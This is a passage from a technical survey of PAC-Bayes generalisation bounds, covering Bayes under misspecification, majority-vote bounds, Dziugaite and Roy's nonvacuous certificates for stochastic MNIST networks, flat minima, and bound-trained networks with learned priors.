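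The evidence and McAllester's bound can rank models differently. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) attributes this to the form of the penalty, which is linear in the KL divergence for the evidence and a square root for McAllester's bound. For example, with 1,000 examples and a loss between 0 and 1, suppose one model has a training loss of 0.30 and a divergence of 10, and a second has 0.25 and 50. Adding KL/n to the training loss, as the evidence does, gives 0.31 for the first and 0.30 for the second, which favours the second. McAllester's bound is 0.408 for the first and 0.428 for the second, which favours the first.

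### When the model is wrong

Bayes' rule weighs the data correctly if the model contains the true distribution. For classifiers that output only a label, the model needs an assumption about noise, commonly that the best classifier is wrong with the same probability θ on every input. A classifier that makes k mistakes on n examples then has likelihood θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. At θ = 0.2, each mistake divides the likelihood by 4, so the posterior is a Gibbs posterior with λ = n ln 4, or 1,386 for 1,000 examples. Catoni's recommended λ grows only like √n, so the gap between the two values widens as n grows.

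Grünwald and Langford's 2004 paper *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* showed how much harm misspecification can do. Their learning problem has one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. Suppose the good one has a true error of 0.2. The bad ones are always right on the 28% of examples that are "easy" and guess by independent coin flips on the other 72%, so each has a true error of 0.36.

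In a sample of n examples, about 0.72n are hard, and a given bad classifier gets all of them right with probability 2 to the power −0.72n. Among the first 2^(0.72n) or so bad classifiers, one will probably have a perfect training record. The construction uses a prior that declines slowly, roughly like 1/k for the kth classifier, so naming this lucky one takes about 0.72n bits. The good classifier is cheap to name, but it makes mistakes on about a fifth of the training labels. Encoding those mistakes takes nH(0.2) = 0.722n bits, where H is the binary entropy,

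$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The lucky classifier scores slightly better per example, and in a large sample this is enough to give it the highest posterior probability. A learner that picks the most probable classifier therefore has an error of 0.36, however much data it is given. Averaging over the posterior does not help if the bad classifiers err slightly more than half the time on hard examples, because their weighted vote then errs there too.

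The learner that minimises the Occam bound does not choose the lucky classifier, because that classifier's square-root penalty alone is √(0.72 × ln 2/2) ≈ 0.50, while the good classifier's bound is about 0.2.

The Bayesian learner would still fail if the good classifier had more prior weight, as long as that weight stayed below 1. It would succeed if the noise assumption were true. In one version of the construction, the good classifier is the best possible predictor, and the model is wrong only because that classifier's mistakes all fall on hard examples. Grünwald and Langford argue that this kind of modelling error is hard to avoid, because modellers seldom know how noise depends on the input. Their result requires a class of infinite VC dimension, and they left open whether it extends to classifiers with real-valued outputs, such as neural networks.

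Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, determined exactly how bad the worst case can be for a randomised predictor. Their learner chooses Q to minimise

$$n\,H(r(Q))+\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q,P),$$

subject to r(Q) ≤ 1/2, with both terms in bits. (They write λ for κ, but it multiplies the divergence, so a large κ corresponds to a small λ in Catoni's bound.) At κ = 1 the learner is equivalent to estimating the noise level from the data and then applying Bayes' rule. The labels may follow any distribution. The only requirement is that some posterior with a bounded divergence from the prior has a true risk of L*.

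For κ up to 1, the worst-case risk in the limit of infinite data is

$$1-2^{-H(L^*)/\kappa}.$$

For larger κ the risk is the solution of an equation. With L* = 0.2 the values are as follows.

| κ | Worst-case limiting risk |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 0.632 |
| 1 (Bayes) | 0.394 |
| 2 | 0.269 |
| 5 | 0.224 |

No fixed κ brings the risk down to 0.2. Zhu and colleagues proved that κ has to grow with the sample, but more slowly than n/log n, and that growth like √n gives the best rate. The minimiser is again a Gibbs posterior, with inverse temperature

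$$\frac{n}{\kappa}\,\ln\frac{1-r(Q)}{r(Q)},$$

so κ proportional to √n makes the inverse temperature proportional to √n as well, like Catoni's recommended λ. In Bayesian terms, a κ other than 1 amounts to a prior on the noise level that changes with the sample size. Every fixed prior on the noise level behaves like κ = 1 in the long run.

More than one temperature can satisfy the equation of Zhu and colleagues, although they state that only one does. For the pair of rules in the earlier example about McAllester's bound, at κ = 2, the equation holds both with almost all the weight on the default rule and with almost all of it on the 200-bit rule. This does not affect the worst-case risks, which concern the global minimum. A learner that integrates over the noise level, as a full Bayesian would, can do at least as badly in the worst case. It is an open question whether a growing κ also repairs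 that learner.

These are worst cases, and the construction includes the bad classifiers only to mislead the learner. For a class of finite VC dimension, the posterior concentrates on the best classifier even if the noise model is wrong. Still, because such cases exist, a learner might choose the temperature by the methods already described instead of accepting λ = n.

### The majority vote and the factor of two

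Few practitioners want a classifier whose predictions are random. The usual alternative is the weighted majority vote, which predicts the label with the most weight under Q. Random forests and boosting combine their classifiers this way.

Let W be the total weight under Q of the hypotheses that mislabel a random new example. The randomised predictor errs on that example with probability W, so the average of W is R(Q). The vote can err only if at least half the weight is wrong. Markov's inequality then gives

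$$R(\mathrm{vote})\le\Pr\left(W\ge\tfrac12\right)\le 2\,\mathbb{E}[W]=2R(Q).$$

In the standard case, the PAC-Bayes-kl bound of 0.284 on the randomised predictor's error doubles to 0.568 for the majority vote, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate of random guessing between two classes.

The factor of two cannot be removed in general. If 51 of 101 equally weighted voters err on the same 20% of examples and no voter errs on the rest, the randomised predictor has a risk of 0.101 and the vote has an error of 0.2. The bound can also be far too pessimistic. If each of three equally weighted voters errs on a different third of the examples, the randomised predictor has a risk of 1/3, but the vote never errs because two voters are right on every example. Germain and colleagues note that a vote can have zero error even when R(Q) is just below one half.

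The average error R(Q) is the same whether the voters make their mistakes on the same examples or on different ones. *Chebyshev-Cantelli PAC-Bayes-Bennett Inequality for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2021) calls this the main weakness of the factor-two bound, since votes work well mainly when mistakes cancel out.

### Bounds that use disagreement

To measure whether mistakes coincide, draw two voters independently from Q. The tandem loss T is the probability that both mislabel a new example, which equals the average of W². Applying Markov's inequality to W² gives

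$$R(\mathrm{vote})\le 4\,\mathbb{E}[W^2]=4T.$$

Andrés Masegosa and colleagues introduced this bound in *Second Order PAC-Bayesian Bounds for the Weighted Majority Vote* (2020). With two classes, T equals R(Q) − D/2, where D is the probability that the two voters disagree. A learner can estimate D from unlabelled data, because checking whether two voters disagree does not require the correct label.

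The C-bound is older and uses the same two averages. It applies the one-sided version of Chebyshev's inequality, which involves the variance of W, and holds when R(Q) is below one half:

$$R(\mathrm{vote})\le\frac{T-R(Q)^2}{T-R(Q)+\frac14}.$$

Here are the three limits for a randomised predictor with a true risk of 0.2.

| Disagreement D | Tandem loss T | 2R(Q) | 4T | C-bound |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
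| 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

The last row has the largest possible disagreement at this risk. On every example, exactly a fifth of the weight is then on wrong predictions, so the majority vote is always right. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule. When D is at least R(Q), the C-bound is the tightest of the three, followed by the tandem bound. When D is smaller, the factor-two bound is the tightest.

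The table assumes that the true averages are known. T can be bounded from a training sample by applying the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to pairs of voters. The prior and posterior over pairs are P × P and Q × Q, so the KL divergence doubles. Suppose the training disagreement in the standard case is 0.3, which makes the training tandem loss 0.05. With a divergence of 20, T is then at most 0.120 and the loss of the vote at most 0.479. This limit on the vote is lower than the 0.568 from the factor-two bound but still well above the 0.284 limit on the Gibbs loss. Seldin gives a version of the tandem bound that is looser but easier to minimise over the weights.

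The choice of bound also affects which weights a learner picks. Minimising the factor-two bound favours the individually best voters and ignores diversity. Masegosa and colleagues found that this could make the vote worse on new data, whereas minimising the tandem bound typically did not. The MinCq algorithm, from *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote*, essentially minimises the C-bound's value on the training data. *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (Viallard, Germain and colleagues, 2021) minimises the PAC-Bayes guarantee itself by gradient descent and obtains non-vacuous bounds.

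Later refinements have brought modest gains. *Split-kl and PAC-Bayes-split-kl Inequalities for Ternary Random Variables* (2022) compared several bounds on votes among five kinds of classifier, including decision trees, nearest neighbours and logistic regression. The PAC-Bayes-split-kl bound was competitive with the tandem bound and sometimes tighter.

### Does averaging earn a better guarantee?

McAllester twice raised this question in his 2003 paper, and the answer depends on the loss. If the loss is convex in the prediction, then by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average loss. Any PAC-Bayes bound for the randomised predictor therefore also holds for the averaged prediction, with no factor of two. For squared error, the loss of the averaged prediction is lower than the average loss by exactly the variance of the predictions under Q.

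Log loss is convex in the predicted probability, so this includes the smoothed language models that McAllester gave as a reason to prefer averaging. He also cites guarantees specific to averaging, proved by Catoni and Yuhong Yang, for estimating a probability distribution from a countable list of models. On average over samples, the KL divergence from the true distribution to the Bayesian mixture is at most that of any single model plus ln(1/P)/n, where P is that model's prior weight. This penalty has no square root, but it is infinite for continuous classes.

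For classification error, a better guarantee has to use some further fact about the voters, because the vote among 101 voters was almost twice as bad as a random draw. If the true averages were known, the tandem bound would fall below R(Q) whenever the disagreement D exceeded 1.5 times R(Q). When R(Q) is 0.2, this requires a disagreement above 0.3, while the C-bound requires one above only 0.275. In the standard case with 1,000 examples, estimation error cancels the gain from the tandem bound. Even at the largest possible training disagreement, the resulting bound on the vote's error is 0.42.

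In 2021, Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues avoided these intermediate quantities by treating each complete vote as a hypothesis. Their posterior is a Dirichlet distribution over lists of voting weights, and their predictor draws a new list for each prediction. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound then applies directly to the average error of the votes. With two classes, that average has an exact formula on the training data, so a learner can minimise the bound by gradient descent.

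Bastian and colleagues removed the remaining randomness by drawing one list of weights and keeping it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the draw, the resulting vote satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(\mathrm{vote}),R(\mathrm{vote})\big)\le\frac1n\left[\ln\frac{Q(w)}{P(w)}+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}\right],$$

where w is the list of weights and P and Q are now distributions over such lists. Suppose the log ratio is 10, with 1,000 examples and 99% confidence. A vote with a training error of 0.2 then has a limit of 0.284, the same as a randomised predictor with that training error and a divergence of 10. If voting brings the training error down to 0.1, the limit falls to 0.168. Averaging does earn a better guarantee in that case, provided that the learner can find good weights without moving far from the prior over lists.

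That gets harder as the number of voters grows, because each voter adds a weight. Complex tasks would need many voters if the learner had to fix them before seeing any data. Bastian and colleagues therefore also split the sample in two, train voters on each half, and use the other half to choose their weights and compute the bound. The bound then covers a weighted average of the errors of two votes, one from each half. In their experiments, the resulting bounds were competitive with those for randomly drawn votes and substantially tighter than the older bounds for a fixed vote.

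## The stochastic MNIST network of Dziugaite and Roy

Useful generalisation bounds are hard to prove for neural networks because the networks often have many more parameters than training examples. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for modern networks of this kind. Their networks had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters and were trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits. The bounds on the true risk ranged from 0.161 to 0.223. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023), which criticises many such bounds, calls the paper a landmark.

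Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, adjusts a network's weights in small steps, each based on a few examples. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had just shown that SGD can fit large networks almost perfectly even to random labels. A network trained on random labels does no better than chance on new data, yet the same architecture predicts well after training on the true labels. A bound that depends only on the architecture and the training error is the same in both cases, so it can't guarantee better-than-chance predictions in either.

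The VC dimension of a network is typically at least its number of parameters. Each image in MNIST, the digit data set, has 784 pixels, so a first layer with just 72 hidden units has 56,448 weights, more than the number of images. Dziugaite and Roy also tried a bound based on the size of the weights. It became vacuous within a fraction of the first pass through the data, even when they shrank the initial weights by a factor of 400. To keep it below 1, they had to penalise large weights so heavily that the training error rose to 20% or 30%.

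### Earlier networks with noisy weights

Hinton and van Camp described a forerunner of this method in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They gave every weight a mean and a variance, and trained both. They argued that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the training labels.

To measure this information, they imagined a sender who transmits noisy weights to a receiver. The sender draws a precise value w from Q and encodes it using P, which takes a message of length ln 1/P(w) plus a constant for rounding. The receiver can then rerun the learning algorithm, reconstruct Q, and recover the random bits that the sender used to draw w. These bits have length ln 1/Q(w) plus the same constant. Subtracting them from the message length leaves ln Q(w)/P(w), and the average of this over draws from Q is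 KL(Q,P).

Hinton and van Camp trained a network with four hidden units and 521 weights on 105 examples, each describing a molecule. Its squared error on new molecules was 0.286 times that of always guessing the mean, compared with 0.317 for the same network with an ordinary penalty on large weights and 0.967 without noise or a penalty. However, the solution with the shortest total description gave nearly all the weights the same value and was useless, which they called "a serious embarrassment". They computed no generalisation bound, and their prior would not have been valid in one because they fitted it to the training data.

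In *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), Langford and Caruana applied the PAC-Bayes-kl bound to networks with two hidden units and 100 or 200 training examples. They trained a network normally and then increased the noise on one weight at a time until the training accuracy fell by a set amount, such as 1%. Unimportant weights could take a lot of noise and therefore added little to the divergence. They then rescaled all the noise by a common factor so that the total loss of accuracy was also 1%. The resulting bounds were nonvacuous, and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bounds for the network without noise. As the paper's title indicates, they apply to the noisy network and not to the original one.

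Testing weights one at a time doesn't work for large networks. Almost any single weight can change without affecting the training error, so the tests cannot separate more sensitive weights from less sensitive ones. Dziugaite and Roy instead used gradient descent to find all the noise levels at once.

### The posterior and the prior

Dziugaite and Roy first grouped the ten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They then trained each network with SGD for 20 passes through the data, starting from random initial weights w₀. This reduced the error on the 55,000 training images to 0.002 or less.

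The posterior Q is a Gaussian centred at w, which starts at the SGD solution. Each weight has its own variance sᵢ², and the noise is independent across weights. The prior P is a Gaussian centred at w₀ with the same variance σ² for every weight. The Gaussian formula for the divergence still applies, but each weight has its own width term, ½(sᵢ²/σ² + ln(σ²/sᵢ²) − 1).

The prior can be centred at w₀ because w₀ is drawn independently of the data. This choice also deals with a problem of symmetry. Reordering the hidden units of a network changes the list of weights but not the predictions, so a layer of 600 units has 600! equivalent versions. A prior centred at zero gives them all the same density, so spreading the posterior over all of them, instead of centring it on one, would reduce the divergence by up to ln 600! ≈ 3,242. However, nobody knows how to compute the divergence of such a mixture.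 The random initial weights break the symmetry, and Dziugaite and Roy expected SGD to leave it mostly broken.

Dziugaite and Roy report much better bounds with the prior centred at w₀ than at zero. A rough calculation for the network with one layer of 600 hidden units shows why. Its initial weights have a squared length of about 583. If the prior were centred at zero with a variance of e⁻⁶ ≈ 0.0025, where the optimisation started, a posterior centre that far from zero would add about 118,000 to the divergence. The divergence they achieved was 5,144.

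The divergence also depends strongly on the prior variance σ². For a fixed posterior over 471,000 weights, doubling σ² from its best value adds about 45,000 to the divergence. Dziugaite and Roy therefore chose σ² after seeing the data, from the grid σ² = 0.1 × exp(−j/100) for j = 1, 2, 3, …. The jth value gets a share 6δ/(π²j²) of the confidence parameter δ, and these shares add up to δ. The starting variance of e⁻⁶ corresponds to j ≈ 370, for which the union bound adds only about 12 to the numerator. Neighbouring grid values differ by 1%, so rounding σ² to the nearest one adds at most about 3 to the divergence.

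### Optimising and certifying

With the cost of the grid included, the kl bound limits the divergence between the empirical and true risks to

$$K=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+2\ln j+\ln\frac{\pi^2 n}{6\delta}}{n-1}.$$

This comes from an older version of the theorem, with ln(n/δ) and n − 1 in place of ln(2√n/δ) and n. The training objective was

$$\text{surrogate loss}(Q)+\sqrt{\frac K2}.$$

Training needs a surrogate loss because the error rate is a step function of the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The surrogate is the logistic loss, scaled so that it is never smaller than the 0/1 loss. At each of the 200,000 steps, the algorithm draws one noise vector, adds it to the weights, and updates w, all the sᵢ and σ² by gradient descent. Widening the noise towards the prior's width reduces the divergence but tends to increase the loss, so the optimisation trades one off against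 the other.

The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality. It still has a useful slope when the bound is far above 1, where the exact inverse of the kl is almost flat.

For the final certificate, Dziugaite and Roy used the exact inverse. They still needed the empirical risk r(Q), an average over infinitely many networks, which they estimated by Monte Carlo. They drew 150,000 networks from Q, measured the training error of each, and took the average, r̂. By the Chernoff bound, with probability at least 1 − δ′ over these draws,

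$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat r,r(Q)\big)\le\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{150{,}000}.$$

With δ′ = 0.01, inverting this inequality gives an upper limit on r(Q) about 0.001 above r̂, compared with about 0.02 above it if there were only 1,000 draws. Dziugaite and Roy then inserted this limit into the PAC-Bayes-kl bound and inverted the kl again. The two failure probabilities, 0.025 and 0.01, add to 0.035, so the certificate holds with 96.5% confidence.

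### The results

In the table, "600 × 2" means two hidden layers of 600 units each. The stochastic errors are those of the randomised predictor Q.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | SGD test error | Stochastic training error | Stochastic test error | KL(Q,P) | Bound |
|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 600 | 471,000 | 0.018 | 0.028 | 0.034 | 5,144 | 0.161 |
| 1,200 | 943,000 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 5,977 | 0.179 |
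| 300 × 2 | 326,000 | 0.015 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 5,791 | 0.170 |
| 600 × 2 | 832,000 | 0.016 | 0.028 | 0.033 | 6,534 | 0.186 |
| 1,200 × 2 | 2,384,000 | 0.015 | 0.029 | 0.035 | 8,558 | 0.223 |
| 600 × 3 | 1,193,000 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 7,861 | 0.201 |
| 600, random labels | 472,000 | 0.508 | 0.112 | 0.503 | 201,131 | 1.352 |

The first row is easy to reproduce. With j = 370, the terms other than the divergence add up to 27, so K = 5,171/54,999 = 0.0940. Solving kl(0.028, p) = 0.0940 gives p = 0.161. The square-root form used in training would give 0.028 + √(0.0940/2) = 0.245, which is much looser because the training error is so low.

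The logarithmic terms, which separated the bounds in the standard case of 1,000 examples, hardly matter here. Removing all 27 would lower the bound by about 0.0005. Dziugaite (2018) observes in *Revisiting Generalization for Deep Learning* that the divergence is typically the largest part of a PAC-Bayes bound, because a prior chosen without the data seldom resembles a posterior fitted to them. Later work reduced the divergence by learning the prior from part of the data, and obtained much tighter bounds.

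A divergence of 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, far less than the 55,000 bits needed to list the labels. For the network with random labels, the divergence is about 290,000 bits. The results therefore agree with Hinton and van Camp's rule about information in the weights.

The bounds are about five to six times the stochastic test errors. They grow slowly with the size of the network. The two-layer network with 1,200 units per layer has more than seven times as many parameters as the one with 300, but its divergence is only 48% larger. The bounds do not account for the slight advantage of the deeper networks. Going from one layer of 600 units to three such layers raises the bound from 0.161 to 0.201, while the SGD test error falls from 0.018 to 0.013.

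The experiment used a single sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, later trained other networks on MNIST samples of different sizes. When each SGD step used one example, the distance between the initial and final weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. At a fixed prior variance, the squared distance in the divergence would then grow at least as fast as n^0.8, so its contribution to K would fall no faster than n^−0.2. The test error in their experiments fell faster, as n^−0.43.

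### Random labels

The 1.352 in the last row is √(K/2) without the training error. Dziugaite and Roy reported it to show that the bound was vacuous. The exact inverse of the kl never exceeds 1 and would give 0.989 here, which is no more useful.

The labels were random coin flips, so the true risk of any predictor is 0.5 and a valid bound cannot be lower. Setting Q equal to P would have given a bound of about 0.52. The optimiser started from weights that had memorised the labels and moved towards this solution, raising the training error from 0.007 to 0.112, but stopped well before reaching it. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the ideal result would have been a training error near 50% and a divergence near zero. The gap between the bounds of 0.161 for true labels and 1.352 for random labels therefore partly reflects an incomplete search.

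### Flat minima

A minimum of the training loss is flat if the weights can change considerably without raising the loss much. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued in 1997 that flat minima generalise better because their weights take fewer digits to describe. Dziugaite and Roy's working hypothesis was that SGD finds good solutions only if a large volume of nearly equally good solutions surrounds them. A PAC-Bayes bound can be used to test for such a region, because a broad posterior over a large region near the prior's centre can have both a small divergence from the prior and a low training error.

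The divergence of 5,144 limits how narrow the posterior can be. Every weight's contribution is non-negative, and a weight whose noise has at most half the prior's standard deviation contributes at least 0.318, so at most about 16,000 of the 471,000 weights, or 3.4%, can have noise this narrow. If every weight did, the divergence would be at least about 150,000 and the bound would be useless. The posterior is therefore nearly as wide as the prior, or wider, in most directions. Even so, the noise raises the training error only from 0.001 to 0.028.

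Flatness is only part of the explanation, because the region must also be close to w₀. In their talk *Deep Neural Networks*, Roy and Džiugaitė (2017) attributed the guarantee to the size, flatness and location of the minima together. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, likewise found that flatness alone cannot ensure generalisation, and used PAC-Bayes analysis to combine it with the norm of the weights. One reason is that flatness depends on the scale of the weights. In a network with ReLU units, multiplying the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and dividing those out of it by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. But the same amount of noise on the outgoing weights then disturbs the output ten times as much, so the same function looks sharper.

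Later research has found more exceptions. Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2025), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, proved that even in convex problems, flat minima can generalise badly and sharp ones optimally. They also showed that two training methods designed to find flat solutions can reach solutions that generalise badly. In large experiments, Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that regularisation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better generalisation. These results are consistent with the PAC-Bayes bound. The bound guarantees a low true risk when the training error and the divergence are both small, but a sharp minimum may also generalise well, in which case its bound is merely loose. A minimum can also be flat by some fixed measure and still lie far from the prior, which makes the divergence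 large.

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) separates two claims in the usual explanation of why networks generalise: that flat minima generalise better, and that gradient descent tends to find them. The MNIST certificates support a version of the first claim for one task. They show that SGD solutions had suitable regions nearby, but not that SGD must find such regions. Dziugaite and Roy left open whether it must, and suspected that the answer might depend on how noisy the labels are.

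*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* makes the related criticism that a tight bound of this kind relies on an unstated assumption, for example that SGD will probably find a flat global minimum not too far from its starting point. The paper proves that for any fixed countable collection of priors, such a bound is not tight for roughly half of all combinations of data distribution and learning algorithm, when the class of networks is rich enough relative to the sample. It concedes that one might not mind this, since a user who computes a bound can see whether it is small, and the MNIST bound was small enough to be informative.

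### Which network the bound covers

The most common objection is that the certificate does not apply to the network that SGD produced. Nagarajan and Kolter want a bound that holds for that network without modification, and they list Dziugaite and Roy's bound as holding only for an "optimized, stochastic network". *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes the mismatch between a guarantee averaged over networks and a single network as one of the main problems with applying PAC-Bayes theory to neural networks.

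Dziugaite and Roy acknowledged that, besides the added noise, optimising the bound moves the centre of the posterior away from the SGD solution. They found that they could not get bounds as tight when they kept the centre fixed.

To see how far it had moved, they measured distances from the new centre in units of the posterior's standard deviations. In every experiment with true labels, the SGD solution was closer to the centre than all of 10,000 random draws from Q. They concluded that the region covered by the posterior still contained the original solution. (With random labels, the centre moved considerably.)

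This test is easy to pass in high dimensions. With 471,000 weights, the squared distance of a random draw from the centre, measured in standard deviations, is about 471,000, give or take 1,000. The SGD solution therefore passes even if its weights have moved by almost one standard deviation in root mean square. A solution much closer to the centre would not resemble a typical draw, because almost no draws land there, and the average error under Q may differ from the error at that solution.

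A later paper by the same two researchers and a colleague makes clear what is missing. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, split the gap between the true and training errors of a learned network h into three parts, using a randomised predictor Q as a stand-in:

$$R(h)-r(h)=\big[R(h)-R(Q)\big]+\big[R(Q)-r(Q)\big]+\big[r(Q)-r(h)\big].$$

They state this for averages over training samples, but it also holds for a single sample. For the network with 600 hidden units, the last bracket is 0.028 − 0.001 = 0.027, which the learner can measure or estimate on the training data. The PAC-Bayes certificate bounds the middle bracket above by 0.161 − 0.028 = 0.133. Estimated from the test errors, the middle bracket is about 0.006.

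The certificate does not bound the first bracket, R(h) − R(Q). On the test images it is 0.018 − 0.034 = −0.016, so adding noise to the original network made its predictions worse. A guarantee for the original network would have to bound this difference without test data.

In their original paper, Dziugaite and Roy replied to the objection. They chose a stochastic network because showing that a randomised predictor generalises is computationally much easier. They wanted to identify some property of SGD solutions that provably implies a small error, and they expected that returning to a deterministic network might require additional structure. Several later methods give guarantees for deterministic networks.

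## Networks trained to minimise their own bound

Dziugaite and Roy first trained an ordinary network and then optimised a bound for a noisy version of it. *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari, 2019) introduced a method of the same name that skips the first stage and trains the noisy network on a bound from the start. *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks* (Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues, 2020) tested the method more widely. The researchers hoped to achieve what they call self-certified learning, which uses one data set both to train a predictor and to certify it, without setting examples aside for testing.

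### Three objectives

Each training objective is an explicit upper bound on the true risk. Write r for the training loss of Q and K for the right side of the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. The classic objective is r + √(K/2), the form that Dziugaite and Roy used. The quadratic objective is the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound, r + K + √(2rK + K²), which is tighter than the classic one when the true risk is below 1/4. The λ objective comes from a 2017 bound by Niklas Thiemann and colleagues. With λ as the inverse temperature (they use λ for what is here λ/n), it is

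$$\frac{r}{1-\frac{\lambda}{2n}}+\frac{nK}{\lambda\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{2n}\right)},\qquad 0<\lambda<2n.$$

This bound holds for all λ in the range at once, so the learner can alternate between improving Q and improving λ. At the best λ, it equals the quadratic bound. If the two objectives lead to different networks, the difference therefore comes from how they are optimised.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues use cross-entropy (the log loss) as a surrogate for the error rate. They raise any probability below 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and divide the loss by ln 10⁵ ≈ 11.5 to keep it between 0 and 1. After training, they compute the certificate for the ordinary error rate, using the exact inverse of the kl and 150,000 sampled networks, as Dziugaite and Roy did.

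### Gradients through sampled weights

The posterior gives each weight a mean μ and a standard deviation s. At each step, the algorithm draws a standard normal number v for every weight and sets

$$w=\mu+s\,v.$$

With v held fixed, w is a smooth function of μ and s. Ordinary backpropagation computes the slope g of the loss with respect to w. By the chain rule, the slope is g for μ and gv for s. The algorithm adds the slopes of the complexity term, which it computes exactly, and takes a gradient step. It stores s as ln(1 + e^ρ), which is positive for any ρ. The whole calculation takes at most twice as much computation as ordinary backpropagation.

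The average of gv over v is s times the average curvature of the loss along that weight. The noise therefore shrinks for weights where the loss curves up steeply, while the complexity term pulls s back towards the prior's width.

Charles Blundell and colleagues had trained networks in this way in 2015, under the name Bayes by Backprop. They wanted a Gaussian Q close to the Bayesian posterior, which leads to the objective

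$$r(Q)+\eta\,\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)}{n}.$$

Bayes' rule gives η = 1 when r is the log loss. In practice, users tune η on validation data, and small values often give the best predictions. At a fixed λ, the λ objective has the same minimiser as this one with η = n/λ, so the requirement λ < 2n means that η must exceed 1/2. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried values of η from 0.00001 to 0.1 for Bayes by Backprop, all well below 1/2. A network trained with such an η can still have a certificate, but the training did little to make the certificate small.

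### Certificates on MNIST without a learned prior

The main test used a network with two hidden layers of 600 units, trained on 60,000 images of all ten MNIST digits. The prior was a Gaussian centred at the random initial weights. The certificates hold with 96.5% confidence. The last row is for a network with two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

| Objective | KL/n | Training error | Test error | Certificate |
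|:---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classic | 0.081 | 0.153 | 0.141 | 0.330 |
| Quadratic | 0.138 | 0.095 | 0.092 | 0.316 |
| λ | 0.186 | 0.074 | 0.073 | 0.328 |
| Bayes by Backprop, η = 0.1 | 0.686 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.552 |
| Quadratic, convolutional | 0.104 | 0.054 | 0.051 | 0.217 |

The errors are those of the randomised predictor. An ordinary network of the first kind had a test error of 0.015. Training with any of the three bounds kept the posterior so close to the prior that it predicted much worse. The network at the centre of the quadratic posterior had a test error of 0.056, which is better than that of random draws from the posterior, but the certificate does not cover it.

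The λ and quadratic objectives have the same minimum, but training with the λ objective did not reach it. Computed on the training loss, the quadratic objective is 0.33 for the network trained on it and 0.41 for the one trained on the λ objective. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues also tried multiplying the divergence by 0.001 during training. This cut the convolutional network's test error from 0.051 to 0.031 but raised its certificate from 0.217 to 0.282.

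The 2019 paper reported a much better certificate, 0.023, for a similar network, also without a learned prior. That figure is hard to believe, because even a network with no training mistakes would need a divergence below about 1,150 nats to reach it with 50,000 examples. The quadratic run in the table has a divergence of about 8,300 nats. The later paper does not repeat the 0.023 figure.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

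Most of that divergence arises because a prior centred at random weights cannot anticipate where training will end. Amiran Ambroladze and colleagues suggested in 2007 that the learner could use some of its data to choose a better prior. The learner fits the prior to m examples and then computes the bound on the other n − m:

$$\mathrm{kl}\big(r(Q),R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt{n-m}}{\delta}}{n-m}.$$

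Here r(Q) is the error on the n − m examples that the prior did not use. The posterior may depend on all n, because the theorem holds for every Q.

Suppose that a learner with 1,000 examples and a training error of 0.2 has a divergence of 100, all of it from moving the centre. Its 99% bound is 0.420. Suppose it then trains a prior on 500 of the examples, which moves the prior's centre nine-tenths of the way to the posterior's. The divergence is proportional to the squared distance between the centres, so it falls to 1, and the bound on the other 500 examples is 0.284. With the standard divergence of 10, the same split lowers the bound only from 0.284 to 0.280, because halving the sample nearly doubles the confidence term divided by the sample size.

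Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues used half of MNIST to train an ordinary network, then centred the prior on its weights and started the posterior from them. For the network with two hidden layers and the quadratic objective, KL/n fell from 0.138 to 0.001 and the certificate from 0.316 to 0.028. The convolutional network's certificate fell from 0.217 to 0.0155. The prior needed dropout, which switches off random units during training, to avoid overfitting its half of the data. The posterior did not overfit, even after 1,000 passes.

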